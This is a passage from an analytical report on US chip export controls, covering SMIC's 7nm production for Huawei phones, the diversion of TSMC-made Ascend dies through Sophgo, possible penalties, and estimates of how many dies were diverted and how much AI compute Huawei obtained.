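SMIC's plant had American machines, and SMIC must have known that Huawei was the customer, because Huawei designed the chip. Under American law, the sale could have been lawful only with a licence. BIS is unlikely to have granted one, because when McCaul asked its head, Estevez, in Congress in March 2024 whether SMIC had broken the rules, he said, "Potentially, yes. We will have to assess."

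Others had been more willing to see a violation. In September 2023 McCaul and other Republicans wrote to BIS that the reports about the phone "suggest a violation of U.S. export control regulations". CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* reports that they also called for a complete blockade of both companies and the prosecution of their executives. CSIS's longer study, which criticizes the controls and how the government had applied them, also describes an apparent violation. At the March hearing McCaul answered his own question: "I'm not a scientist, but I would say they did," as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Both companies had previously denied wrongdoing, according to Alper and Freifeld.

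The Mate 60 Pro processor is a rare case in which a chip is nearly enough by itself to prove a breach. Huawei had put it in its own phone, and no factory could have made it without American equipment, so a teardown that identified the foundry established almost everything the rule requires. It could not show whether any of the factory's machines had arrived illegally.

Huawei may also have committed a breach when it designed the chip. American companies sell all the mature software for designing 7nm chips, and they had not been allowed to renew Huawei's licences since 2020. In March 2023, Huawei announced that it had its own design tools for 14nm chips. CSIS thought it implausible that Huawei had finished 7nm tools in time to design the processor for a phone launched that August, so its sources suspected that Huawei had used pirated software.

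The Commerce Department opened an inquiry after the launch, and Raimondo promised the "strongest possible" action to protect national security. Nearly seven months later, the department had still not decided whether SMIC had made the chip legally, and Estevez would not say whether BIS was investigating the company. In November 2024, McCaul was still demanding that BIS inspect all of SMIC's plants and complaining of the bureau's "overall aversion" to enforcing the controls against China's chip industry. In 2026, BIS imposed a large penalty on an American company over machines supplied to SMIC, but the case did not concern Huawei's chip.

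### Could SMIC make enough of them?

On 19 September 2023 Raimondo said the United States had "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips "at scale". If SMIC could produce only a few good chips at a huge loss, the phone was mostly propaganda, and the controls were working reasonably well.

Huawei's own plans are a reasonable measure of "at scale". According to CSIS, Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with 7nm chips in 2023, and analysts with ties to its suppliers reported a target of 60 million phones for 2024, most or all with such chips. One industry source told CSIS that SN1 and SN2 together could process 35,000 wafers a month and were using about a third of that capacity for 7nm. At 550 processors per wafer, that third would produce 77 million dies a year before losses to defects. The number of working dies depends on the yield, and people disagreed widely about what it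 was.

| Source of the estimate | Yield | Good processors per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate in CSIS's shorter analysis | 15% | 12 million |
| Industry sources in CSIS's longer study | 50% | 39 million |
| Defect density reported by Patel and colleagues | 86% | 66 million |

The last yield comes from the simple model e^(−DA), with a die area (A) of 1.07 square centimetres and a defect density (D) of about 0.14 (presumably per square centimetre), a figure Patel and colleagues had heard from sources in China. The model doesn't account for chips that work but are too slow or use too much power.

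With the lowest yield, Huawei could not have met even its 2023 target. With the middle one it could, but it would have needed more wafers for 2024. The difference matters far more for accelerators. In the same model, a process that yields 50 percent on the phone processor would yield about 1 percent on a die the size of the Ascend 910C's, against 39 percent for the process that Patel and colleagues described. (Designers can improve on this by switching off faulty parts of a die and selling the rest.)

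The doubts had a technical basis. In its shorter analysis, CSIS expected the extra passes to make 7nm production with DUV unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2024 that SMIC could not reach commercially meaningful volumes if it tried to advance without EUV: "The yield is going to kill you."

Patel and colleagues thought that the West was underestimating SMIC, and they cited two kinds of evidence. In TechInsights' published images, the transistors and lower wires looked clean and uniform, which would be unusual for a process with terrible yield. Huawei's phones also performed much alike. A manufacturer short of good chips tends to loosen its standards, so buyers get chips of uneven quality. That had happened with a Qualcomm processor made by Samsung, whose speed could differ by more than 10 percent between phones.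 Patel and colleagues conceded that none of this was "bullet proof", and their comparison of Huawei's phones relied on posts in Chinese forums.

They also estimated how many wafers SMIC's lithography machines could process. They had heard that the first 7nm factory would have 15 immersion machines by mid-2024. They assumed that each could print 165 layers an hour, half of what ASML advertises for its latest model, and that every wafer needed 60 layers. If the machines ran for all 720 hours of a month, they could process 15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60, or about 30,000 wafers. No machine runs without stopping, but the other assumptions were deliberately cautious. By this estimate, lithography would not limit Huawei's phone production.

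Later phones settled most of the argument, because a company that can barely make a chip does not put it in one product line after another for two years. In April 2024, TechInsights found a newer SMIC-made processor, the Kirin 9010, in Huawei's Pura 70. Fortune (2024) noted then that experts had thought the Mate 60 Pro might be a one-off. The Kirin 9020 followed in the Mate 70 at the end of that year. TechInsights called it an "incremental improvement" on the 9010, according to a news report posted on SemiWiki. It was another 7nm chip, and Fortune (2024) concluded that Huawei was still about five years behind TSMC. *Huawei launches new tri-fold smartphone* (Cheng, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the company was using the 9020 in a folding phone and, for the first time in four years, publicly named the Kirin processor in a new device.

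Raimondo's statement may have been accurate on the day, since three weeks of phone sales could not show much about scale, but it was a poor forecast. Phone sales can't show the yield, because a company with enough state support can sell chips at a loss. CSIS estimated that a subsidy of $4.2 billion a year would cover the full cost of 35,000 7nm wafers a month at TSMC's prices. A government that was then preparing a $40 billion chip fund could afford that.

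Both camps also predicted what would come after 7nm. CSIS's shorter analysis said that the lack of EUV put a "hard stop" on anything smaller. Patel and colleagues expected a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 from a process they already called N+3, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 arrived in 2025, in the Kirin 9030, and took SMIC past the supposed stop but not to 5nm. Ahmad and Wagner's teardown put its density at 113 million, below the forecast. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives Huawei's own, higher figure of about 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro. But TechInsights found N+3 "substantially less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to Reuters' *Huawei Mate 80 series uses improved China-made chip* (2025).

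### Huawei's claim of a chip free of American parts

In September 2026 Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two dies. Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) describes the stacking as a way around the controls on manufacturing equipment. Journalists differed in how they reported Huawei's claim about the chip's independence from US technology. In Amir's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (2026), the claim is that the chip has no US-made components. TechRepublic's *Huawei’s $3,000 Mate XT2 Takes Aim at Apple’s Foldable Plans* reports a narrower claim, that the chip's *core* components are free of technologies that the United States restricts.

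If the claim is only that no American company made a part of the chip, a laboratory could check it by opening the package and identifying the dies. It would also be a modest claim, because the Kirin 9000S, whose die SMIC made in Shanghai with American machines, could probably have passed the same test in 2023.

The narrower version seems to be about design. Huawei says it designed the main processor cores, the graphics unit, the AI unit and the modem itself. In 2023 it still used some cores licensed from Arm, a British company. Analysts could look for licensed blocks by comparing the chip's layout with known designs. They would learn much less about the software Huawei's engineers had used, for which they would need the company's design files and licence records.

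The most important possibility is that SMIC made the chip without American equipment. The factory's machines would then no longer bring the sale under the August 2020 rule, though American design software still could. No teardown can establish that the equipment was not American. According to IT之家, an online commentator concluded from circulating photographs of the two dies that SMIC had used N+3 for the logic and N+2 for the memory. Even if that is right, SMIC developed both processes in factories full of foreign tools, and identifying them would not show which tools are there now.

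To find out, inspectors would need a list of every machine on the production line, with serial numbers, and records of spare parts, software updates and repairs. They would have to visit the factory to check the list against the machines there, and look inside the Chinese-made ones, since CSIS reported in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers were buying components from the foreign suppliers of their American rivals. McCaul's letter complained that American companies and officials had "essentially no means" of verifying even where licensed machines ended up inside SMIC.

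Huawei also made this kind of claim in 2019, when it declared its phones America-free, according to Amir's article. TSMC was then making Huawei's processors with American equipment, and in May 2020 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, justified the new rule by saying that Huawei's effort to replace American products was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, was more modest in late September 2026, telling reporters that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

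## How did TSMC-made dies get into Huawei's Ascend accelerators?

Observers generally believed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B, the data-centre accelerator that preceded the 910C, until TechInsights identified its main die as TSMC's in October 2024. Some had made the opposite mistake when the Mate 60 Pro appeared, suspecting that its Chinese-made processor was an old TSMC chip.

The belief probably began by elimination. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 but had to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020, and SMIC was the obvious Chinese foundry to take over. Photographs of the bare dies then seemed to confirm it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* discussed images published by a user called Kurnalsalts that showed large differences between the two accelerators' computing dies.

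| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed process | TSMC N7+ | SMIC N+1 |
| Die size | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| AI cores | 32 | 25 |
| Die area per core | 14.3 mm² | 26.6 mm² |

The article gave two possible reasons why the newer die was so much larger despite having fewer cores. SMIC's process might fit far fewer transistors into each square millimetre, which "would not be surprising", or Huawei might have enlarged the cores so much that it had to cut some, which seemed unlikely.

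The 910B's new layout is not evidence of a new foundry if Huawei would have redesigned the chip anyway, and the die area suggests that it would have. The 910B has 1.87 times as much die area per core as the 910. SMIC's N+1 was about as dense as TSMC's first 7nm process, and TSMC advertised N7+ as at most 20 percent denser than that, so a move to SMIC would have made the same circuits only about 1.2 times as large. Area per core is a crude measure, because the die also contains memory interfaces and other circuits, but a change of foundry alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.2 and 1.87.

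TSMC has several 7nm processes, which the photographs also could not show. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* confirmed in July 2024 that the original 910 used N7+, which prints a few layers with EUV. The 910B turned out to use N7HPC, a high-clock-speed variant of TSMC's earlier 7nm process. Even an analyst who cut open the 910B and found that its dimensions did not match the 910's could have wrongly ruled out TSMC, unless the laboratory also had reference data for N7HPC.

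The mistake made SMIC look more capable than the evidence justified, because dies this large are much harder to make than phone processors. After the teardown, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) concluded instead that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips reliably.

### From the teardown to Sophgo

TechInsights easily identified the 910B's main die as N7HPC, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The analysts were less sure about the packaging, which resembled TSMC's own method of mounting dies and memory on a silicon interposer, but they suspected a Chinese copy. If so, TSMC supplied only the silicon, and a Chinese company assembled the accelerator where TSMC could not see it.

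TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* dates the die analysis to 9 October 2024. TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them, and TSMC notified the US government, according to a source in The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that by 18 October TSMC was responding to a news report that American officials were investigating its work with Huawei. Bloomberg made the teardown public on 22 October, citing sources who knew the unpublished findings.

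TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, that it had approached the Commerce Department on its own initiative and that it knew of no investigation into the company. But early reports differed on what had alerted TSMC. DIGITIMES's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reported that TSMC had gone to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip similar to the Ascend processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reported that TSMC had uncovered Huawei's plan and refused to make the chip.

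TSMC may well have refused an order at some point, but it had certainly filled others, since TechInsights had the finished die. In October 2024, TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a type of chip it had made for a customer "might have been diverted to a restricted entity" or built into such an entity's product, according to its annual report for that year.

The annual report does not name the customer, but Reuters and The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified it as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo had ordered a chip from TSMC that "matched" the one in the 910B, and that TSMC suspended shipments to the company. Sophgo had split off in 2020 from Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. TechSpot reported that, according to Reuters' sources, Huawei had given its design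 to Sophgo when sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Sophgo had passed the design on to TSMC.

In a statement quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Sophgo replied that it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". It also sent TSMC a detailed report on its own investigation. The denial is less credible because it does not explain how Sophgo came to order a die that matched Huawei's.

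TechInsights found that the die from TSMC was the accelerator's main computing die, which would be of little use to anyone but Huawei. This does not fit the innocent explanation that a reader offered in the comments under Shilov's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The reader suggested that Huawei might simply have bought ordinary processors from Sophgo, which sells them to anyone, for use among the dozens of lesser chips on an accelerator card. That explanation fitted the first reports, which mentioned only a TSMC chip within a multi-chip system.

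Huawei said it complied with American rules and no longer worked with TSMC. It also denied ever launching a 910B. The denial may be true if "launching" means announcing publicly, but TechInsights took one apart, and heise reports that Chinese cloud companies such as Baidu were said to have received the accelerator.

The evidence is strongest for TSMC's part. A laboratory identified the process, and TSMC has since accepted that it made the die. The evidence for Sophgo's part comes from unnamed people who described confidential orders, and TSMC's decision to cut the company off supports their account. The public evidence for the last step, from Sophgo to Huawei, comes from the same unnamed people and from the match between the designs. Contracts, payments or shipping records would be stronger evidence, and investigators may have them.

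Three months later, on 15 January 2025, the US government announced that it was adding Sophgo to the Entity List, effective the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, many of them with Sophgo in their names. Officials will review licence applications to supply these companies under a presumption of denial.

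BIS said it listed the companies because they supported China's development of advanced chips, supplied Chinese public security agencies and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not say that they had diverted anything, and a listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company endangers American interests. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, went further in a letter to BIS that the committee published in August 2026. He called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" and put the number of dies that Huawei obtained in the millions (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

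### Why did TSMC's checks not stop the order?

Sophgo would have passed a foundry's simplest check, a search for the customer's name on sanctions lists, because it was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders. Its connection to Bitmain may even have reassured TSMC. heise thought any involvement with Huawei would be surprising because Bitmain relied on TSMC's modern processes and had a lot to lose.

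The next check is on the chip itself. The customer describes what the product is for and gives the foundry a layout, which is the pattern of shapes to print in each layer. The foundry can verify that the layout is manufacturable without knowing who will use the chip. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC argues that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into what happens to its customers' products, and that export controls often depend on performance that a foundry may be unable to verify independently. That year, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

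This defence is reasonable for exactly how fast a chip runs, but less convincing for what kind of chip it is. The 910B's die is very large, has 25 similar cores and connects to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC had the complete layout, and even outsiders could recognise an AI processor from a photograph.

American law gave TSMC limited reason to investigate who its chips were for. The August 2020 rule applied only if TSMC knew that they were for Huawei. US export regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. But a foundry might not meet that definition if it simply believed a plausible customer.

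A second rule could also have covered the order. Since October 2022, the most powerful AI chips had needed a licence for China whoever bought them, and Moolenaar's letter describes the Ascend dies as "controlled". TSMC could have misapplied this rule by relying on what Sophgo told it about the chip. In January 2025, BIS tightened the checks it expects of foundries. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), a further rule stops foundries from relying on the customer's specifications for a chip's performance.

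There were several warning signs. Sophgo specialised in chips for particular tasks such as video analysis, and was increasingly using RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. A very large data-centre die was an unusual product for such a company, though chip designers do enter new markets.

The order was also large. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7nm wafers through Sophgo. That equals about half a percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue of $90 billion, so it would hardly have stood out in TSMC's accounts. But it would have looked very large next to Sophgo's own sales, and a foundry can ask a young company who will buy so many accelerators.

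TSMC had also manufactured an earlier chip in this family, the original Ascend 910, until 2020. Shilov wrote that Sophgo's design closely resembled it, although his earlier article on the die photographs, published before anyone connected the chip with Sophgo, had called the 910B "massively different". Both descriptions are fair, because the two chips have related architectures but differ in size, number of cores and process. Software that searched for copies of the old layout could easily have missed the new one, though an engineer who knew the 910 would have had a better chance of recognizing it.

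Finally, the 910B's packaging suggests that Sophgo received the dies unpackaged. A foundry that also packages an accelerator sees the memory and the finished product, but one that ships bare dies has to trust the customer's account of where they will go next. Customers can have ordinary commercial reasons for using another packaging company, so this alone should not have stopped the order. Together with the other signs, though, it gave TSMC a reason to ask for the names of the packager and the final buyer.

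Whether TSMC asked such questions is not public. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC had contacted both the customer and the Commerce Department when the order "first raised concerns", but did not say when that was. TSMC's responsibility depends heavily on the timing. If the concerns arose only after TechInsights called, TSMC had missed the signs. If they arose earlier, investigators would want to know how many wafers it shipped in the meantime.

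### When did TSMC make the dies?

TechInsights announced in August 2025 that it had received the newer Ascend 910C and completed its first analyses. In October it reported that TSMC had made the dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples also contained older-generation high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei must have obtained separately.

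The TSMC die in the 910C did not come from a second diversion. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one "analyzed by this organization in October 2024" and was neither manufactured more recently nor made with more advanced technology. SemiAnalysis also describes the 910B and 910C as using the same die. The 910B has one and the 910C has two, so Huawei could build the newer 910C from dies it already had.

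TSMC's reply caused a misunderstanding about dates. A SemiWiki post says that TSMC made the 910C's dies before it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and a few lines later that it made them in October 2024. Both dates are wrong. TSMC stopped selling to Huawei under Huawei's own name in 2020, and TechInsights analysed the die in the 910B in October 2024.

If the dies had come from Huawei's 2020 stockpile, TSMC would have had no reason to report a possible diversion by another customer. The original Ascend 910, which TSMC made for Huawei at the time, also used a different die made on a different process.

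The best available dates come from Moolenaar's letter, which says Huawei obtained the dies through Sophgo "in 2023 and 2024". TSMC's suspension of shipments in October 2024 fits the end of that period. The beginning is less certain, because heise reports that Chinese companies were said to have had the 910B since 2022. If that is true, either some dies were older than the letter suggests or the first ones had another origin.

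TSMC may not have made every Ascend die. In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs and that "every single one used TSMC dies". They do not give the number of samples, so a substantial share of production could have come from elsewhere. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counted dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025. The early observers were therefore wrong about the 910Bs that laboratories opened, but SMIC does seem to have made some of the others.

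### Where does the American case against TSMC stand?

*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) summarises a Reuters report of 8 April 2025. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. It was unclear how or when that might happen. The report is the source of the figure in the common claim that TSMC has paid, or is about to pay, a $1 billion fine.

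Other reports soon dropped the "could". Eight days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and by October Notebookcheck was reporting that the company had already been fined. Neither report cited a decision by BIS.

The amount looks like a legal maximum. TechSpot explains that penalties can reach twice the value of the unlawful transactions, and twice SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million is $1 billion. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum, as it did on Applied Materials in February 2026, but Mondaq notes that most settlements are lower, often much lower.

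The Applied Materials penalty is further evidence that BIS had not fined TSMC $1 billion by then. According to Fenwick, it was the second-highest in the bureau's history. The hard-drive maker Seagate had agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei. A $1 billion fine for TSMC would have pushed Applied Materials into third place.

TSMC writes in its annual report for 2025, published in spring 2026, that it has been "cooperating with the authorities' requests" for information and documents since October 2024. The only material legal proceeding it lists is a dispute over five American patents. As of early December 2026, neither TSMC nor BIS appears to have announced a penalty or settlement over the Sophgo dies. The case may still be open, or the government may have stopped pursuing it.

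TSMC seems to be preparing for the possibility of an adverse finding. In its report for 2024, it focused on partners and third parties who might divert its chips. In its report for 2025, it also argued that foundries may be unable to verify a chip's performance, and warned that it "could be found in violation" if a customer's product turns out to need a licence that TSMC did not obtain.

A case against TSMC would be harder to make than the one against Applied Materials, which shipped machines to a company on the Entity List. TSMC sold to an unlisted customer, so under the Huawei rule BIS would have to show what TSMC knew or deliberately ignored. The rule on powerful AI chips might be easier to use, because BIS would instead have to show that a die of this kind needed a licence for any Chinese buyer.

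### Does TSMC still make other chips for Huawei?

Shilov ended his article on Sophgo by writing that "Proxies work and only one has gotten caught." SemiAnalysis has since named other products that it suspects also came through proxies. In April 2025 it reported a rumour that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company, but said it could not verify the rumour.

By September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had written that they believe TSMC is making network switches for Huawei through shell companies. These switches connect the accelerators in Huawei's large AI systems, and the analysts think Huawei is stockpiling the switches. They also believe TSMC made Huawei's data-centre processor, the KunPeng 930, on its 5nm process, which is a generation ahead of the one used for the Ascend dies.

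They argue mainly from motive and precedent. Every chip Huawei can get from TSMC leaves more of SMIC's limited capacity for Ascend dies, and Huawei has used an intermediary before. They write of "ample evidence" that Huawei is still using shell companies, but a claim about a particular chip needs evidence from that chip or from the orders for it. They include a picture of the KunPeng 930, but a picture alone misled people about the 910B.

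A laboratory could test much of the KunPeng claim. SMIC has no process as dense as TSMC's 5nm, so measurements of the die should show clearly which of the two made it. Identifying TSMC would not prove a recent diversion, because TSMC was already making 5nm chips for Huawei in 2020. Analysts would also need to show that the die was too new to have come from Huawei's old stockpile, for instance because it used a version of the process that TSMC introduced after the cut-off.

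## How many dies were diverted, and how is that known?

TSMC must know how many wafers it shipped to Sophgo, the Chinese company that apparently ordered Huawei's dies in its own name, but neither TSMC nor the American investigators have published the number. Outside estimates range from more than 2 million dies to about 3 million.

### Who made the estimates?

The lowest figure, more than 2 million, comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made that many logic dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei now had all of them. Because the figure is a minimum, it is consistent with a true total of 3 million.

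The higher figures followed in April. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made "nearly three million" chips that matched Sophgo's order, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Heim also wrote of about 3 million dies in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Patel and colleagues gave a figure of 2.9 million eight days after the Reuters report.

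Heim's figure and the one from Patel and colleagues may well be the same number, rounded differently. Heim's essay doesn't explain the count, and Patel and colleagues attribute theirs to SemiAnalysis's own model of data centres. Both could have talked to the same people, or one could have heard the number from the other. So the officials and whoever produced the figure of nearly 3 million may be the only two sources.

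Later repetitions of this figure add little evidence for it. Chris McGuire also writes "nearly three million" in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He worked on chip policy in the US government until early 2025 and may have seen better evidence, but the figure had been public for months by the time of his analysis.

### Do the numbers fit the money?

A rough check is to work out how many wafers the dies would need and what Huawei would have paid for each. A standard wafer is a disc 300 millimetres across. A common estimate of how many dies fit on it is

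πd²/4S − πd/√(2S),

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the 910B's die, with an area of 665.61 square millimetres, the result is 106 minus 26, or about 80. CSIS also counts 80.

Patel and colleagues think Huawei spent $500 million. The table divides that amount by the number of wafers needed if every die works, and then by the number needed if 70 percent do.

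| Working dies | Wafers at 100% yield | Price per wafer | Wafers at 70% yield | Price per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 25,000 | $20,000 | 36,000 | $14,000 |
| 2.9 million | 36,000 | $13,800 | 52,000 | $9,700 |
| 3.0 million | 37,500 | $13,300 | 54,000 | $9,300 |

CSIS estimates that 35,000 7nm wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year at TSMC's prices, which is $10,000 a wafer. At that price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which hold 4 million dies. A yield of about 73 percent would give 2.9 million working dies.

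TSMC could plausibly have reached such a yield by 2023. CSIS reports that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020. Those dies were larger than Huawei's, at 826 square millimetres. In the simple yield model e^(−DA), where D is defect density and A is die area, the same defect density would give a yield of 49 percent on Huawei's die, and half that density would give 70 percent. The 50,000 wafers would therefore contain about 2 million good dies if TSMC had not improved since 2020, and 2.8 million if it had halved its defect density. Both published estimates are believable, and this calculation can't show which is more accurate.

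The $500 million figure is also less certain than it looks. It is half of the possible $1 billion fine, the most that BIS could impose on sales of that size. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* noted that the size of the possible fine seemed to reveal how much Huawei had bought. Patel and colleagues published their figure shortly after news of the possible fine, and they may have just halved the fine. If so, $500 million is a minimum, because Reuters' sources spoke of "$1 billion or more" and BIS might not ask for the maximum. At $10,000 a wafer and a 70 percent yield, every further $100 million would buy another 560,000 working dies.

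The check is more useful against very low die counts. If Huawei had obtained only 300,000 dies for its $500 million, it would have paid around $100,000 a wafer.

### How much computing power did Huawei get?

Patel and colleagues write that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, at one die per 910B and two per 910C. That count assumes no dies are lost during packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, the dies for 1.05 million 910Cs would produce about 790,000 working ones.

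Analysts usually compare accelerators by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance on paper. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 910Cs and delivers 300 petaflops (300 million billion calculations a second) in a 16-bit number format common in AI, or 0.78 petaflops per 910C. An H100's figure is 0.989 petaflops, so a 910C equals about 0.79 H100s. Each die then equals about 0.4 H100s, assuming that a 910B is half as fast as a 910C.

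| Diverted dies | H100-equivalents, no packaging losses | H100-equivalents, 75% survive packaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 790,000 | 590,000 |
| 2.9 million | 1.15 million | 860,000 |
| 3.0 million | 1.18 million | 890,000 |

Heim's estimate of about 1 million H100s for 3 million dies falls between the last two figures.

Real performance is probably lower. Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents ignore memory, software and the connections between chips, and that Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance at inference (running a finished model) but was unattractive for training new models. McGuire cites the same 60 percent when discussing training, where that figure is too high if CSIS's account is right.

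An H100 can calculate twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support. For models that can use this format, a 910C is worth about 0.4 H100s even by its rated specifications.

### How many could SMIC make itself?

SMIC was also producing Ascend dies, and analysts disagree even more about its output than about TSMC's. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on each SMIC wafer worked fully, a yield of 20 percent. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a yield of about 40 percent. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggested that it might include dies that worked but were slower than intended, for which Huawei had little demand.

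Mizuho Securities, a brokerage, estimated a yield of around 30 percent for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). It is unclear whether this figure is for dies or finished accelerators. If 40 percent of dies worked and 75 percent of packages survived, the overall yield would be 30 percent. People who quote different yields may therefore not always disagree about the factory's performance.

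CSIS's 20 percent yield figure for the 910B is, if anything, higher than the yield of SMIC's phone processors suggests. CSIS puts the phone processor yield at 50 to 70 percent, and the simple defect model then predicts only 1 to 11 percent for a die as large as the 910B's. The 910B's yield could be higher than that because real defects tend to cluster, which spares more large dies than the model assumes, and because the phone figure may exclude chips that work but are too slow.

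Estimates of SMIC's capacity agree more closely. CSIS reported that SMIC was processing 20,000 7nm wafers a month in early 2025 and expected to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. Patel and colleagues, counting 7nm and denser processes together, conservatively estimated 45,000 for the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *DeepSeek* (2025), Gregory Allen's testimony to a House committee, also gives 50,000 for the end of 2025, but Allen wrote the CSIS study too, so the testimony is not an independent source.

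CSIS calculates that if SMIC used all 50,000 wafers for Ascends, it would get 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses, but Huawei would have no processors for its phones. McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, that Huawei's phones alone used more than 50 million chips a year. At 550 processors per wafer and a yield of 50 to 70 percent, the phone chips would take 11,000 to 15,000 wafers a month, more than half of SMIC's capacity at the start of 2025.

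McGuire also gave two sets of assumptions about Ascend production, one he called generous and one with lower numbers, to show that Huawei could not match Nvidia in 2027. They also show that the number of accelerators is hard to infer from the number of wafers. The last row applies both sets to 20,000 wafers a month.

| | Generous | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers used for Ascends | 50% | 25% |
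| Dies that work | 30% | 10% |
| Packages that survive | 75% | 50% |
| 910Cs per year | 1.08 million | 120,000 |

An inspector who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC processed could still be wrong by a factor of nine about how many accelerators came out.

### Why did estimates for 2025 differ fourfold?

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Others expected far more.

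| Source | Accelerators in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 |
| Mizuho, cited by TechNode | 700,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate relies on the same counts of stockpiled parts as the estimate from Patel and colleagues, so it does little to confirm theirs. McGuire attributes a much lower forecast to SemiAnalysis, 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators in 2025. This conflicts with the firm's own report, where Patel and colleagues give a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, for what Huawei could build in 2026 with Chinese memory.

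The estimates differ partly because people count different things. Of the 805,000 accelerators, which include ones with TSMC dies, 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest were 910Bs, so they contained about 1.5 million dies. Patel and colleagues also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which would have contained between 500,000 and 750,000 dies. The accelerators from both years would then have contained 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3.0 million if it lost a quarter of them in packaging.

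That is close to the number TSMC had supplied. Huawei could therefore have shipped about 800,000 accelerators in 2025 even if SMIC had supplied very few dies. If the official figure of 200,000 referred only to accelerators with Chinese-made dies, both it and the 805,000 figure could be correct. McGuire reports the statement as being that China would "make" this many, which is consistent with that reading.

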